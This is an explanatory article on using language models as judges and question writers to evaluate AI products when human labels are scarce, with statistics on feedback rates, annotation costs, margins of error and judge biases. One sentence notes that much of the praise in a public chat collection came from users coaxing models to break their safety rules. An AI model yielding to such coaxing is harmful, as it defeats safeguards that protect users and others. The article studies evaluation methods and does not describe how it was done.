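# Synthetic ground truth: evaluating AI systems with model-made labels when human labels are few

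## What synthetic ground truth is and why human labels are scarce

Synthetic ground truth is a set of labels that a language model produces and a team treats as the correct answers when evaluating an AI system. "Ground truth" is the older machine-learning term for such answers, which people have traditionally supplied. Companies that build support assistants, coding tools and search products on language models want to know how often these products answer well, before release and after every change.

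The *system under test* is the application or model whose quality a team measures. An *input-output pair* is one request to that system and its response. A *human label* is a person's judgement of one output, such as "correct" or "incorrect". A *synthetic label* is a language model's judgement used in place of a person's, and a *labelling model* is any model that produces one. Human labels are the standard here by convention, although people also make mistakes and disagree with each other.

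Teams usually turn to model-made labels because human labels are scarce. Arize's *LLM App Evaluation*, a guide for developers, calls getting human feedback on even one percent of input-output pairs "a gigantic feat" that most teams never manage. Arize sells evaluation tools, so it benefits if readers believe this, and it gives no data or source for the claim. The claim also covers two different sources of human labels: clicks from users, which are free but which a team can't require, and judgements from paid annotators, which are limited only by how much the team will pay.

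### Ratings from users

Many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Trade blogs commonly say that users rate 1 to 3 percent of interactions. tianpan.co's *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* (2026) gives that range without citing a source, and Miguelañez's *Feedback Collection UX* also gives it.

First-hand counts exist, but each one counts something different. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) sampled 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and logged about 36,000 turns over nine weeks. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,000 sessions of a Chinese consumer assistant, all from users who had agreed to share their logs. At Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted heart reactions, which users leave by pressing and holding on a message. *How Well Does AI-Generated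 Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) put like and dislike buttons on automated comments about the English essays of 1,899 university students. The oldest counts come from a public research chatbot that Meta put online in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) covers its launch, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) covers about its first three months.

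| Product | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google coding assistant (Nam and colleagues) | Thumbs up or down, per turn | 0.6% |
| Same | Conversations with at least one thumb | 2% |
| Chinese consumer assistant (Hong and colleagues) | Dislikes only, per session | 0.16% |
| Meta AI (Han and colleagues) | Hearts only, per model message | about 0.1% |
| Essay comments (Coyne and colleagues) | Likes and dislikes, per comment a student viewed | 3% |
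| Same | Likes and dislikes, per comment the tool wrote | 0.4% |
| Research chatbot at launch (*BlenderBot 3*) | Likes and dislikes, per turn (larger model) | 7% |
| Same chatbot, August to November 2022 (Xu and colleagues) | Likes and dislikes, per bot message | about 4% |

These figures depend heavily on the base used. The 597 ratings in the essay course are a respectable share of the comments that students opened but a tiny share of everything the tool wrote, and a team that wants to know how good its outputs are in general needs the larger base. The figures that count only dislikes or only hearts would also be higher if they included every kind of click. Given these caveats, one percent seems a fair guess, and perhaps a generous one, at the share of outputs that users rate with buttons in a product in ordinary use, though the research chatbot's rate was several times higher.

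In the trial deployment described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants were told to report on each analysis they finished, and they sent in 96 reports for 111 conversations. That ratio isn't a true response rate, since one analysis could span several conversations, but it is two orders of magnitude higher than what Google's buttons collected. Users withhold ratings mostly because nothing prompts or rewards them. In the survey for *Constraining Participation* (2024), about a third of the ChatGPT users who explained why they had never rated an answer hadn't known that they could. People interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) found it easier to rewrite the prompt, and some gave up on the task if it wasn't working within 15 or 20 minutes.

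### Who clicks

User ratings don't come from a random sample, which makes a small number of them less useful. In the essay course, half the students never opened the feedback tab, 259 students supplied all the ratings, and ten heavy users supplied a median of 18.5 each. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings that users gave to Anthropic's assistant Claude, cautions that notably good and notably bad conversations may both be over-represented. Ratings also depend on the topic. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one. Satisfied users often leave without comment, and only 1.25 percent of user messages in the conversation logs behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) expressed approval.

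The skew has no known direction, so a team can't correct for it by assuming that unhappy users rate more often than happy ones. Langfuse, another vendor of monitoring tools, warns that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings overrepresent unhappy users. But 92 percent of the ratings in the essay course were likes, and users of the research chatbot split about evenly.

The chatbot data also give a rough measure of how wrong clicks can be, because Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge the bot's messages independently. Users liked about 48 percent of the messages they rated, while crowdworkers called 83 percent of the bot's messages good. Some of this gap arises because users tended to rate worse messages. Weighting the crowdworkers' verdicts by the number of messages under each button gives about 68 percent good among rated messages, against 82.5 percent among unrated ones. The other 20 points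 are disagreement between users and crowdworkers, who approved of more than half the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical. A click and an annotator's label may not measure the same thing. Coyne and colleagues encountered this problem when they hired teachers to score a sample of the essay comments. The teachers gave an average of 4.12 to comments that students liked and 3.83 to comments that students disliked. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison was weak because there were only 45 dislikes in the whole course.

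### Feedback hidden in the conversation

Users also give feedback on an answer in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations from two public collections and marked every user turn after the first for feedback on the preceding answer. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected on a site where people compare models, and WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. They counted praise, rephrased requests, complaints, corrections and demands for missing detail as feedback. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of the user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

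User feedback proved hard to detect automatically. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini search the fully annotated conversations, it found 36 percent of the feedback, and 61 percent of what it flagged was feedback. Praise was also a doubtful sign of quality, because many of the prompts that led to praise in the LMSYS collection were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, with the user encouraging it. Training a model on the content of users' complaints improved its performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

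Other teams have searched for narrower signals. Nam and colleagues looked only for positive or negative feeling in developers' prompts and found it in about 8 percent of turns, more than thirteen times the rate of thumbs ratings. Hong and colleagues found 10,337 repeated and 4,773 rephrased requests in the same 40,000 sessions that yielded 65 dislikes. All three groups used a language model to find or confirm such signals because there were too many logs to read by hand. This kind of feedback is therefore already partly synthetic, since it relies on a model's interpretation of what a user thought. The user may also be mistaken, because people can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

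### Labels from paid annotators

A team can avoid the self-selection by choosing the outputs itself and paying people to judge them. The cost is the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one takes, the hourly rate, and the number of people who judge each output.

Elastic's *1 year and 1 million messages later* reports 209,220 conversation threads across the software company's five AI tools in 2025. One percent of that is 2,092 threads. If an annotator needs five minutes per thread and costs $60 an hour (both figures are assumptions), labeling them takes 174 hours and costs about $10,500. Arize describes a common practice in which several annotators label each example independently and a label stands if two out of three agree. With three annotators, the total rises to 523 hours and about $31,400. If the subject requires doctors or lawyers at, say, $200 an hour, three labels per thread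 cost over $100,000 in total.

At this size, labeling one percent with a single annotator is a month's work for one person. That is a real expense, and a small team may well decide against it, but "gigantic" overstates it. The word fits much larger products, such as a consumer assistant with a billion messages a day. Labeling one percent of those would require ten million labels a day, which at one minute per label would keep more than 20,000 people busy full time.

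Published projects with paid annotators tend to stay under the line. Coyne and colleagues hired four teachers, each with at least nine years' experience, who rated 581 of 144,790 comments, or 0.4 percent. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge roughly 15,800 of 2.76 million bot messages, about 0.6 percent, with three workers on each. Neither team treated this as a shortfall. Coyne and colleagues aimed for about 600 ratings, whatever share of the total that was, and they were right to set the target as a number of ratings.

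### Why the number of labels matters and the share hardly does

Suppose a retailer is testing a support assistant before release. The assistant uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a design in which the system fetches documents, here the shop's help pages, then answers from them. The team runs it on 10,000 customer requests and keeps the outputs. Staff label a random sample of 100 of the outputs as correct or incorrect, and mark 76 correct.

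How close is 76 percent to the figure that the staff would have reached had they labelled all 10,000? The standard margin of error for a proportion is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct outputs in the sample and n is the number of labels. The factor 1.96 makes this a 95 percent margin: if the team repeated the draw many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true figure. With p = 0.76 and n = 100 the square root comes to 0.0427 and the margin to 8.4 points, so the assistant's accuracy plausibly lies anywhere from about 68 to 84 percent. With 1,000 labels the margin shrinks to 2.6 points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

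The formula doesn't include the total number of outputs. A more exact version adds a factor of √( (N − n) / (N − 1) ), for n labels out of N outputs, but this barely matters unless the team labels a large part of the whole. The factor is 0.995 for 100 labels out of 10,000 and 0.99995 for 100 out of a million, so the margin is between 8.3 and 8.4 points in both cases. If the team instead labels a fixed one percent of outputs, the margin depends heavily on the total. One percent of a thousand outputs is ten labels and a margin of about 26 points, while one percent of a million is 10,000 labels and a margin of 0.8 points.

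The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample. It would give a margin of 0.3 points around 48 percent for the roughly 107,000 clicks on the research chatbot, but crowdworkers put the bot's quality at 83 percent. More clicks of the same kind would have narrowed the margin without bringing the estimate closer to the crowdworkers' figure.

For a rough overall score, a hundred random labels are a decent start, and several hundred are often enough. (A margin of 3 points at 76 percent accuracy takes about 780.) More specific questions can require more labels. Suppose the retailer's assistant invents a refund policy in one of every hundred answers. A random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing no such answer (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366), and it takes about 300 labels to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If the staff find none in 100, the true rate could still be as high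 as about 3 percent. Splitting the 100 labels by customer group also leaves few for each group. If a fifth of the customers write in Spanish, they get about 20 labels, with a margin of about 19 points. A group that makes up 5 percent of traffic gets about five labels, too few for the margin formula to be reliable.

New versions use up labels fastest. Each time the retailer's engineers change the assistant's prompt or swap the underlying model, it writes new answers, and the old labels describe answers it no longer gives. Suppose the team labels 100 fresh outputs from a second version to compare it with the first. Both samples are uncertain, so at accuracies near 76 percent the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, too wide to reliably detect a real improvement of four points. Labeling 100 outputs for each weekly change would take 5,200 labels a year and still not distinguish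 most versions from their predecessors. Arize also recommends evaluating every call an application makes to a language model, and a single user request can trigger many calls. The need for repeated labeling is a better argument for synthetic labels than the one-percent figure, because a team can usually afford one good human sample but seldom a new one for every version, customer group and component.

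### What a model can supply instead

Synthetic ground truth comes in three kinds, and they differ in what the labelling model reads and what it writes.

A *verdict* is a label on an existing output. The labelling model, called a *judge* in this role, reads the customer's question and the assistant's answer, often with the help page the assistant fetched, and marks the answer correct or incorrect. Arize's sample instructions take this form and require a one-word reply. The wording of such instructions considerably affects the judge's verdicts.

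A *reference answer* is a label attached to an input. Before the assistant answers, a labelling model reads the customer's question, ideally along with the right help page, and writes what a correct answer would be. The team later compares the assistant's outputs with that text.

For a *question-answer pair*, the model writes the input as well as the reference answer. Given the page on returns, for example, it might write the *synthetic question* "Can I send back shoes I have worn once?" and then answer it. This requires no questions from real customers, which is why Arize recommends synthetic datasets for applications that have not launched. The risk is that real customers ask about other things, or word their questions in ways that no model would.

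A verdict applies to only one output, so when the retailer releases a new version and runs the 10,000 requests again, the judge has to assess all the new outputs. That may be cheap, but the staff's 100 labels also need replacing, which is not. A reference answer can be reused with every new version because it depends on the question and the help page, not on what the assistant wrote. It goes out of date only when the facts change, for instance when the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. A program can check a price or a date against a reference answer by exact matching, but when the assistant replies in free prose, a judge is usually still needed to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

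In the retailer's case, the judge can label all 10,000 outputs, including the 100 that staff have already labelled. Those 100, which each have a human and a synthetic label, form the *calibration sample*. The team can use them to see how often the judge's labels differ from the staff's and in which direction. Statistical methods can then use those differences to correct the judge's score on the full 10,000.

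## Having a model mark existing outputs right or wrong

The retailer's team can have a judge model mark all 10,000 of its assistant's outputs in an afternoon. The instruction and evidence given to the judge affect how closely its verdicts match the staff's, but the kind of question it answers matters even more. The procedure has six steps.

1. *Define one failure.* A reply can invent a policy, leave out a condition, strike the wrong tone or come in the wrong language. One verdict on all of these would be hard to act on, so each failure gets its own. The retailer's team starts with replies that misinform customers about the shop's rules.
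2. *Write the criterion.* This is the test that separates correct from incorrect, in words that two members of staff would apply the same way. It has to cover borderline cases, or the judge will settle them in some way that the team never chose.
3. *Choose the evidence.* The judge needs the customer's question and the reply. The team can add the help page, a reference answer or both.
4. *Fix the answer format.* The last line should hold one of a few set words, so that a program can count the verdicts.
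5. *Run the judge.* The team first tries the instruction on a *tuning set*, a few dozen outputs that staff have labelled for this purpose, and rewords it where the judge goes wrong. These outputs have to stay out of the calibration sample, because a judge looks better than it is on the examples that shaped its instruction. Then the judge marks all 10,000.
6. *Store each verdict with the judge's version.* That means the exact model snapshot, the text of the instruction, the sampling settings and the date. If the assistant's score later moves from 76 to 79 percent, the team needs to know that the judge hasn't changed in the meantime. This is easy to get wrong. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four judges but had logged only general model names, and couldn't establish afterwards which snapshots had answered.

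### A sample instruction and a half-right reply

The instruction below follows the outline of the one that *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) gave its labelling model. The original also rules out outside knowledge and ends with a fixed phrase.

> You are checking a reply from a shop's support assistant. Use only the help page below, not what you know about other shops.
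>
> Mark the reply "correct" if it meets both conditions:
> (a) the help page supports every statement in the reply about the shop's rules;
> (b) the reply covers each thing the customer asked, as far as the help page allows, and includes any condition that would change what the customer does.
>
> Otherwise mark it "incorrect". Ignore length, tone and spelling.
>
> Question: [the customer's message]
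> Help page: [the text, with numbered sentences]
> Reply: [the assistant's output]
>
> First list what the customer asked. For each item, give the number of the help-page sentence that answers it and note whether the reply covers it. Then write one word on the last line: correct or incorrect.

Suppose a customer asks, "Can I return a jacket I bought in the sale, and will I get my money back?" Under the rules on the shop's help page, customers can return sale items within 30 days if the tags are still on, but the refund is only store credit. The assistant replies, "Yes, you can return sale items within 30 days as long as the tags are still on."

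Everything in that reply is true, but it doesn't answer the second question, and the customer may well post the jacket expecting cash. The reply passes under condition (a) alone. With condition (b) added, the judge should list both questions, find the store-credit rule on the help page, see that the reply omits it, and write "incorrect".

Judges often miss omissions of this sort unless the instruction makes them check for missing content. Zhang took 200 ambiguous questions from a public collection called ASQA, each with a reference answer that covers several readings of the question, and built an incomplete answer to each from the first half of the short answers ASQA gives for it. The judges chose between "supported", "partially supported" and "unsupported". The table gives the share of the 200 incomplete answers that each judge labelled "partially supported" under three of the several instructions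 Zhang tried.

| What the judge checks | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim in the answer, against the reference | 55.5% | 16% | 12.5% |
| The answer as a whole, with a rubric that mentions completeness | 70% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Each claim in the reference, against the answer | 95% | 87% | 74.5% |

Checking an answer claim by claim doesn't produce a list of what is missing. Adding the word "completeness" to the claim-by-claim instruction didn't close the gap with the rubric when tested on a smaller slice of the data. Claim-by-claim checking did as well as the rubric or slightly better on a different set of questions, where the wrong answers were popular misconceptions and the judge had to spot a contradiction.

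Judges that work from the reference can also be too strict. When Zhang had two models write full answers freely, judges that checked every claim in the reference passed only 16 to 38 percent of them. Some of those answers were incomplete, so the true error is smaller than this suggests. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and was more lenient than the constructed labels, accepting, for example, the date on which the states ratified the 13th Amendment although the reference also covered its passage. For every judge, claim-by-claim checking agreed with the hand labels on one or two more answers than the rubric did.

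The team has to decide how complete it wants replies to be before it can say which judge is better. The sample instruction sets a moderate standard by having the judge list the customer's questions rather than every rule on the help page, because a page on returns may have twenty rules and a good reply wouldn't repeat them all.

### What evidence to give the judge

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same judge different inputs. One of their cases came from a collection of RAG outputs in which people had marked the errors. A user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't settle the question. The judge read this cautious, well-written reply three times without the passages and reported no error. When given the passages, it reported that one gave a price range of $100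 to $300 per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale when they gave three judges 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it passes. Guessing scores 50 percent. The judges scored between 56.5 and 58.7 percent without the document and between 77.5 and 79.5 percent with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but was barely more accurate, with or without the document. Kumar and colleagues work at a company, Hosho, and many of the numerical predictions they wrote down in advance failed, but the judges were more accurate with the document in all eleven of the collections that supplied the claims.

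Adding a reference answer is riskier. On news summaries, a judge that saw only the summary wrongly flagged 80 percent of the correct sentences. Giving it the article cut this to 31 percent, but when Kumar and colleagues also added a good human-written summary, the figure rose back to 70 percent. They attribute the rise to the judge treating accurate details as errors when the reference summary leaves them out.

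The reference helped on factual questions with a single right answer. Balanced accuracy was 64.5 percent with only the question and answer, 85.2 percent with the source text added, and 91.9 percent with the reference instead of the source text. Part of that last gain arises because a correct answer in this collection simply repeats the reference. A reference also helped in an older test with mathematics. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 accepted a wrong solution in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call and was then given its own solution as the reference.

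Some support questions, such as "How long do I have to return this?", have one answer, and a reference answer would probably help the model mark replies to them. Others, such as "My parcel arrived damaged, what now?", have many good replies, and for these the help page is safer evidence than a reference answer.

The judge's verdicts also depend on which help page it gets. Suppose the assistant fetches the page on full-price returns by mistake and, following it, promises the jacket's buyer a cash refund. A judge that receives the same page will mark the reply correct. Its verdicts then measure whether the assistant sticks to its source, but not whether customers get the right information. To measure that, somebody has to give the judge the page that the assistant should have fetched. An irrelevant page can also cause false complaints. The judge that Kumar and colleagues used made 20.9 of them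 per error-free answer when its source text belonged to another question, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one.

The judge can work from short excerpts of the source. In a test on 166 answers, it found 90.8 percent of the errors when given only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about a tenth of the text, compared with 92.7 percent when given the full text. It also made slightly more false complaints with the excerpts. Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered detection by half a point, so the sample instruction does both. The judge was less accurate when it had to restate a long source before judging. Kumar and colleagues ran each comparison once, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

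### How many categories to offer

Many teams ask for a score from one to ten, hoping to capture degrees of quality that "correct" and "incorrect" lose, but judges' scores don't seem to be that precise. ELITR-Bench, a 2024 test of how well models answer questions about meetings, used GPT-4 to score answers out of ten. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) reports that these scores formed only three distinct groups when compared with human scores: one to two, three to five, and six to ten. An answer that scored nine was not reliably better than one that scored six. Scores can bunch together on a five-point scale too. When Kumar and colleagues used one, 192 of 298 responses received a five.

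Perez Tapia and colleagues chose a scale of zero, one and two for this reason. Even with that scale, their judge and a human rater ranked three systems differently on 32 questions. They agreed on the best system but put the other two in opposite orders. With one rater and so few questions, either ranking could have been wrong.

Using two categories has a practical advantage, because the retailer can directly compare the share of replies the model marks "correct" with the share that staff mark correct, and can apply the margin-of-error formula to it. An average of 7.4 out of ten can't be compared this way unless staff score on the same scale and use it the same way. However, two categories don't distinguish a false reply from one that is accurate but incomplete. The retailer can recover that distinction by asking for separate verdicts on conditions (a) and (b). The jacket reply would then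 get "yes" for accuracy and "no" for completeness, which also shows the engineers what to fix.

### Several votes, or a judge that uses tools

A judge can give different verdicts on the same reply from one run to the next. Running it three times and taking the majority can help, but usually less than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, a judge that is right 90 percent of the time would produce a correct majority 97.2 percent of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The judge that lacked the passages on building costs missed the error in all three runs, and more runs would hardly have helped.

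Voting therefore removes random slips but leaves systematic mistakes in place. There is some evidence that the slips matter. In a single run on 300 responses, Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers over three rounds in response to a judge's complaints, and used a program to count how many of the user's requirements the answers met. The share rose from 85 percent to about 93 percent when the judge read each answer three times, but only to 87 percent when it read each answer once.

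Cost is seldom a reason to skip the extra votes. Suppose each call takes 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output, where tokens are the word fragments that providers bill for. At the list prices that Kumar and colleagues give, one pass over the retailer's 10,000 outputs costs about $5.50 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $75 with Claude Opus 4.8, and three passes cost about $16.50 and $225.

A panel of different models should do better than one model voting three times if the models make different mistakes, but figures from Zheng and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude compare pairs of chatbot answers. Where both parties picked a winner, the models agreed with each other 94 to 96 percent of the time, but with people only 83 to 87 percent of the time. If Claude contradicts GPT-4 in 5 percent of cases, a majority vote of the three can overrule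 GPT-4 in at most 5 percent. These are old models, and some of the gap arises because people are inconsistent, but a team shouldn't assume that models from three vendors will make independent judgments.

To catch other errors, a judge needs information that rereading the output can't supply. Suppose the retailer's assistant replies, "I've cancelled your order." The judge has to check the shop's database to see whether the order is cancelled. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on judges that search for documents, run code or inspect files before giving a verdict. Under its definition, such a judge must gather evidence, verify a specific point or reconsider a judgement in light of another check. Extra calls, votes and role names such as "critic" aren't enough.

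Some of these judges plan their own checks as findings come in, while others follow a fixed routine. A fixed routine is enough for cancelled orders. The judge looks up the order, compares its status with the reply, and gives the verdict. You et al. also compiled scores for five tool-using judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly concern which answer people prefer, where there is often nothing to look up, so the scores may understate how much tools help with work like the retailer's. They still give a team no reason to add tools when the help page already contains the answer.

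The judge can also be much smaller than a chat model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a classifier with 210 million parameters on about a million synthetic labels. It matched judges up to 70 times its size at comparing answers with references, and took about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. Kumar and colleagues got mixed results with a small model that tests whether one text follows from another. It found errors in RAG outputs as well as a language model did, but in another test it flagged 92 percent of correct summaries because it mistook paraphrasing, which support assistants do all the time, for error.

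### Why agreement was 97.5 percent in one study and 68 percent in another

In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 36 open models answered questions from 15 public tests of multiple choice, reading comprehension and mathematics. Another model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, was given each question, response and reference answer, and labelled whether the response's final answer meant the same as the reference. Eleven people made 3,212 annotations on a random sample, and the synthetic labels matched theirs 97.5 percent of the time. Agreement ranged from 96.3 percent on a test of popular misconceptions to 99.4 percent on competition mathematics problems.

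Not all of the remaining 80 disagreements were the model's mistakes. In a third, the answer could reasonably be marked right or wrong. People had plainly misread something in 19 percent, and the model had in 17 percent.

In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) instead had GPT-5.2 choose one of two answers to the same question. The data came from LMArena, a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better answer. In the 39,716 comparisons left after removing ties, GPT-5.2 picked the visitor's favourite 68.34 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

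GPT-5.2 is the stronger of the two labelling models, so the gap mostly reflects the task. Nemotron had to decide whether two usually short answers meant the same thing, which two careful people would nearly always agree on. GPT-5.2 had to predict which answer a visitor would prefer, without knowing whether that visitor wanted a brief answer or every step. Human experts also disagree about which answer is better. Those who compared chatbot answers for Zheng and colleagues agreed with each other 81 percent of the time when both picked a winner. They judged different questions and models, so 81 percent isn't an exact ceiling for GPT-5.2, but it is a fairer comparison than 100 percent.

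The agreement rate also depends on which votes the researchers count. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported 87 percent agreement between GPT-4 and visitors to the same site. That figure covers only the 1,944 of 3,066 votes in which both the visitor and GPT-4 picked a winner. GPT-4 counted as picking a winner only if it chose the same answer regardless of which came first. Across all 3,066 votes, agreement was 64 percent. Xu and Sun made GPT-5.2 pick a winner every time, even in close calls.

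Even 68 percent can flatter a judge. For the 5,360 comparisons that involved one particular model, GPT-4-1106-preview, agreement between GPT-5.2 and the visitors rose to 72.05 percent. But visitors preferred that model in 76 percent of those comparisons, so a judge that voted for it every time without reading anything would have scored higher. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the visitors' was only 0.18. (Agreement statistics that allow for this come up with the calibration sample.)

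With 97.5 percent agreement on 10,000 outputs, the judge and the staff would differ on about 250, and the overall score could be off by at most 2.5 points, if every disagreement ran in the same direction. A team can rely on such a judge for short, checkable answers in English if the reference answers are right, which the agreement figure doesn't measure. At 68.34 percent agreement, the judge and the staff would differ on nearly 3,200 outputs. Many of those errors may cancel out, but the judge could still easily rank two chatbots of similar quality in the wrong order, so its verdicts are weak evidence and need human labels beside them.

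The retailer's task lies in between, so neither published figure applies to it. The help page settles most of the facts, but condition (b), whether the reply leaves out something that would change what the customer does, is partly a matter of opinion.

### Position and length bias

Some errors come from features of an answer unrelated to its quality. A judge may favour answers from its own model, which matters most when the judge and the system under test are related. Its verdict may also depend on the answer's position or length.

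*Position bias* is a judge's tendency, when comparing two answers, to prefer one because it comes first or second. To detect it when comparing replies from the old and new versions of the retailer's assistant, the team runs each comparison twice with the order swapped and counts how often the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues ran this test on pairs of answers that the same model had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 percent and the early Claude in 24 percent. When the verdicts were inconsistent, the judges mostly favoured the answer that came first.

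That test was deliberately hard because the answers were nearly alike. Zhang tested two newer judges on pairs in which one answer was plainly worse, using 20 to 25 pairs from each of three collections. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 4 percent of the verdicts. Newer models may be less prone to the bias, but the easier pairs could also explain the result. Two versions of the same assistant often write nearly identical replies, so the retailer's comparisons will resemble the harder test.

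The usual remedy is to keep both runs, count a win only when the same reply wins in both orders, and treat everything else as a tie. This doubles the number of calls. Putting the replies in random order is cheaper and stops the bias from favouring either version on average, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three worked examples to the instruction, which raised GPT-4's consistency from 65 to 77.5 percent but quadrupled the cost of each call. They didn't adopt this, partly because consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

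*Length bias*, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. It can affect verdicts on single replies as well as comparisons. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and inserted a GPT-4 rewording of each list before the original, so that every item appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2. Zhang tested newer judges with milder padding, a single added sentence openly labeled as filler. This changed at most 2.5 percent of the verdicts on misconceptions and 2 to 10 percent on the ambiguous questions, in samples of 40 and 50 answers respectively.

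The retailer can run a similar test on its own judge. The team takes 50 replies that the judge marked incorrect and pads each with a few sentences that repeat what it already says. The padding adds no new facts, because those may make the reply correct. The judge then marks the padded replies and also re-marks the originals, because some verdicts will change by chance. If clearly more of the padded replies than the originals are now marked correct, the judge is rewarding length.

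Remedies for length bias are more limited. Zheng and colleagues tested none, although their results suggest that a better judge helps a good deal. Telling the judge to ignore length is easy but may not be enough. In Zhang's test, GPT-4.1 changed 5 of its 50 verdicts on the ambiguous questions even though the rubric called for robustness to style. A criterion tied to specific facts should be less prone to the bias than asking which reply is better. If the padding test still shows a problem, the team can compare versions of the assistant only on replies of similar length, so that a new version doesn't gain points just by writing more.

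## Having a model write questions and reference answers

A judge can only mark replies to questions that somebody has asked. The retailer has a log of 10,000 customer requests, but if it brings in new rules for sale items, the log won't include any questions about them. It will then need synthetic questions, as does a company that hasn't launched. A labelling model can write these questions and their reference answers from the documents the assistant will use.

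*Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method as "generate then filter". A team samples passages, has a model write questions and answers from them, and discards the bad pairs. Writing the pairs is easier than filtering them, and most of the decisions that shape the test are about which pairs to discard.

### One help page, five candidate questions

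The team first cuts its help pages into passages and draws some at random. Taking several questions from each document saves effort but yields less information per question, because an assistant that can't find or understand a page may fail every question about it. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, took five questions from each of 20 documents in three of their four collections. If each document supplies m questions, a set of n questions is equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same document. If ρ were 0.2, those 100 questions would be equivalent to about 56 independent ones.

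Suppose the retailer draws this passage:

> 1. You can return sale items within 30 days of delivery if the tags are still on.
> 2. We refund sale items as store credit.
> 3. We take $5 for return postage out of the credit.
> 4. The credit expires after 12 months.

A model that has just read this tends to write questions like "According to the passage, how does the shop refund these items?", which no customer would ask. Filice and colleagues therefore instruct the model to assume that users have never seen the document, and never to mention it. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives nearly the opposite advice in *Ground truth generation and review best practices for evaluating generative AI question-answering* (2025). Its sample instruction has the model name the source document and its date in each question, so that a search can match the question to the right passage. That may suit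 staff who look up numbered policies with several versions, but it would make the test much too easy for an assistant that serves a shop's customers, because each question would name the document that contains the answer.

Next, the model writes the answer and copies the sentences that support it. A program can catch invented quotations by checking that each quotation appears word for word in the passage, which takes very little computation. AWS also asks for a "fact" of three words or fewer, with acceptable variants, so a program can look for it in the assistant's reply. For the question about refunds, the fact would be "store credit".

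The table shows five pairs that a model might write from the passage, and what happens to them.

| Question | Reference answer | Sentences quoted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will I get my money back for a jacket I bought in the sale? | No, you'll get store credit, minus $5 for return postage. | 2, 3 | Kept |
| Will I get my money back for a coat I bought in the sale? | No, you'll get store credit, minus $5 for return postage. | 2, 3 | Removed as a duplicate |
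| Can I swap a sale jacket for a bigger size? | Yes, within 30 days if the tags are on. | 1 | Rejected because the passage doesn't support the answer |
| How long until it runs out? | 12 months. | 4 | Rejected because a search leads to the page on gift cards |
| Do the tags have to be on if I return something from the sale? | Yes. | 1 | Removed because models answer it correctly without the page |

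The pair about swapping sizes would do the most damage if it stayed in. Its quotation is genuine, so it passes the word-for-word check, but sentence 1 is about returns and the page doesn't mention exchanges. An assistant that said it couldn't find a rule on exchanges would lose a point, and one that made up the same policy as the labelling model would gain one.

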